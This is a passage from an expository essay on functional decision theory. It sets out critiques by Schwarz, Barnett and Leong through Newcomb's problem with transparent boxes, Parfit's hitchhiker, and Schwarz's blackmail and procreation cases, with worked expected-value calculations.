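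Schwarz recommended major revisions when he refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, and he later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. He also doubts that your credences would still be probabilities after such a supposition, because you would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, and basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. And since a decision function covers many problems, we need to know whether changing its answer in Newcomb's problem also changes its answers to others. If it does, you might have to choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

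Schwarz also rejects the charge that CDT requires impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a causal decision theorist imagines you one-boxing while your decision function still returns "both boxes". Schwarz sees no reason why she should. In the situation she imagines, you one-box and your decision function returns "one box".

Both critics suggest supposing something possible instead. Schwarz suggests supposing that you are the kind of agent who one-boxes. Barnett develops a theory along these lines by distinguishing two readings of "your decision function could have given a different answer". It can mean that the function you actually have could have returned something else, which is impossible, or that you could have had a different function. Barnett intervenes on your policy, a physical fact about which act you take in each decision problem. The toy machine's policy is the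 position of its switch, so this intervention matches the second row of the table and gives a history that obeys the machine's rule.

Letting the past vary with your choice can also go too far, as one of Barnett's examples shows. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you preregistered last year, you get $100 off, but you don't remember whether you did. If p is your credence that you preregistered, then

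U(sign up) = 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50

You should sign up only if p is at least 0.5. But the best plan for both years was to preregister and then sign up. Under a theory that required you to do your part in the best plan, you would have to sign up even if you had almost certainly forgotten to preregister. Barnett thinks a carefully stated policy-based theory can avoid this result. To do so, it has to treat last year's form differently from yesterday's scan.

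### When you can see the million

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the game with transparent boxes, the predictor put in the million if it expected you to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. If you see the million there, CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

Under FDT, the calculation still includes the case where the box is empty, even after you see the million. Seeing it only tells you that you are choosing what your procedure returns when you see a full box. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you would take both boxes if you saw an empty one.

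Answer "one box": 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Answer "both boxes": 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this advice by comparing it to Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take him to the city only if he is going to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing. Many people think he should pay, though they would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two decisions have the same structure, and suspect that people judge them differently because of how the stories are told. They acknowledge that the driver's story has moral overtones, and a two-boxer might pay because she owes the driver her life.

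The critic of CDT wanted to compare only consistent histories, but a perfect predictor can leave just one, with nothing to compare it to. If you see the million, you are going to one-box, because no history in which you take both boxes is consistent with what you see.

Leong tried to restore a real choice with the erasure model, which he has since given up. In this model, you set aside the fact that you can see a million dollars. Two consistent histories then remain. In one, you see a full box and take only that box. In the other, you see an empty box and take both boxes. The first pays $1,000,000 and the second $1,000, so you should one-box.

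He also had to explain what the predictor predicts about a two-boxer, who never sees a full box. He solved this by treating the agent as a program and asking what it would return if given an input that represents a full box. An input can describe a situation the program will never be in.

The amount you erase also matters. If one-boxing leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and you erase everything about how you decide, one-boxing no longer has a definite payoff. Leong suggested evaluating a policy for all the choices together. But you are still comparing your own history with one that you can see isn't yours. The erasure model requires you to ignore a million dollars you can see, whereas a two-boxer ignores a link between her brain and her choice.

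Soares thinks the description of the problem is incomplete. If someone tells you that you can have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you will take the bonk, then taking the cookie would make the description false. You therefore need to know what would happen if you took it. In the transparent-box problem, the predictor's rule settles this, because people who would take both boxes find an empty one. If the predictor is fallible, Soares would consider separately the cases where it reasoned accurately and where it didn't. Carlsmith wondered whether someone looking at the million could reply that taking both boxes would just show she was in the second case. Soares answered that she doesn't control the predictor's accuracy.

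### Schwarz's blackmail and procreation cases

Schwarz thinks FDT's advice in such cases is insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this position again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

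In a similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so you should refuse even after you receive the letter. If the error rate is above 0.1%, you should pay.

FDT's defenders argue mainly that its followers do better. Schwarz says this depends on how we measure success. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. FDT's followers do better overall only because they face blackmail less often. He would design a successful agent by changing what it wants, for example by giving it enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in. It could then follow CDT and still deter blackmailers.

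One commenter on Schwarz's post objected that, with perfect prediction, nobody who follows FDT could ever face this blackmailer, and that, with imperfect prediction, FDT does better more often than it does worse. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but he thought a better test was to compare the theories across many decision problems, however people came to face them. A commenter also passed on an argument from LessWrong that if you refuse, you are probably only a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

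In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, which leaves you much less happy than someone who follows CDT. The first commenter argued that the story makes no sense, because the same reasoning would have to apply to your grandfather and every ancestor before him. Schwarz replied that he had only said your father probably followed FDT, and that in that version he couldn't see any statistical sense in which people who follow FDT do better.
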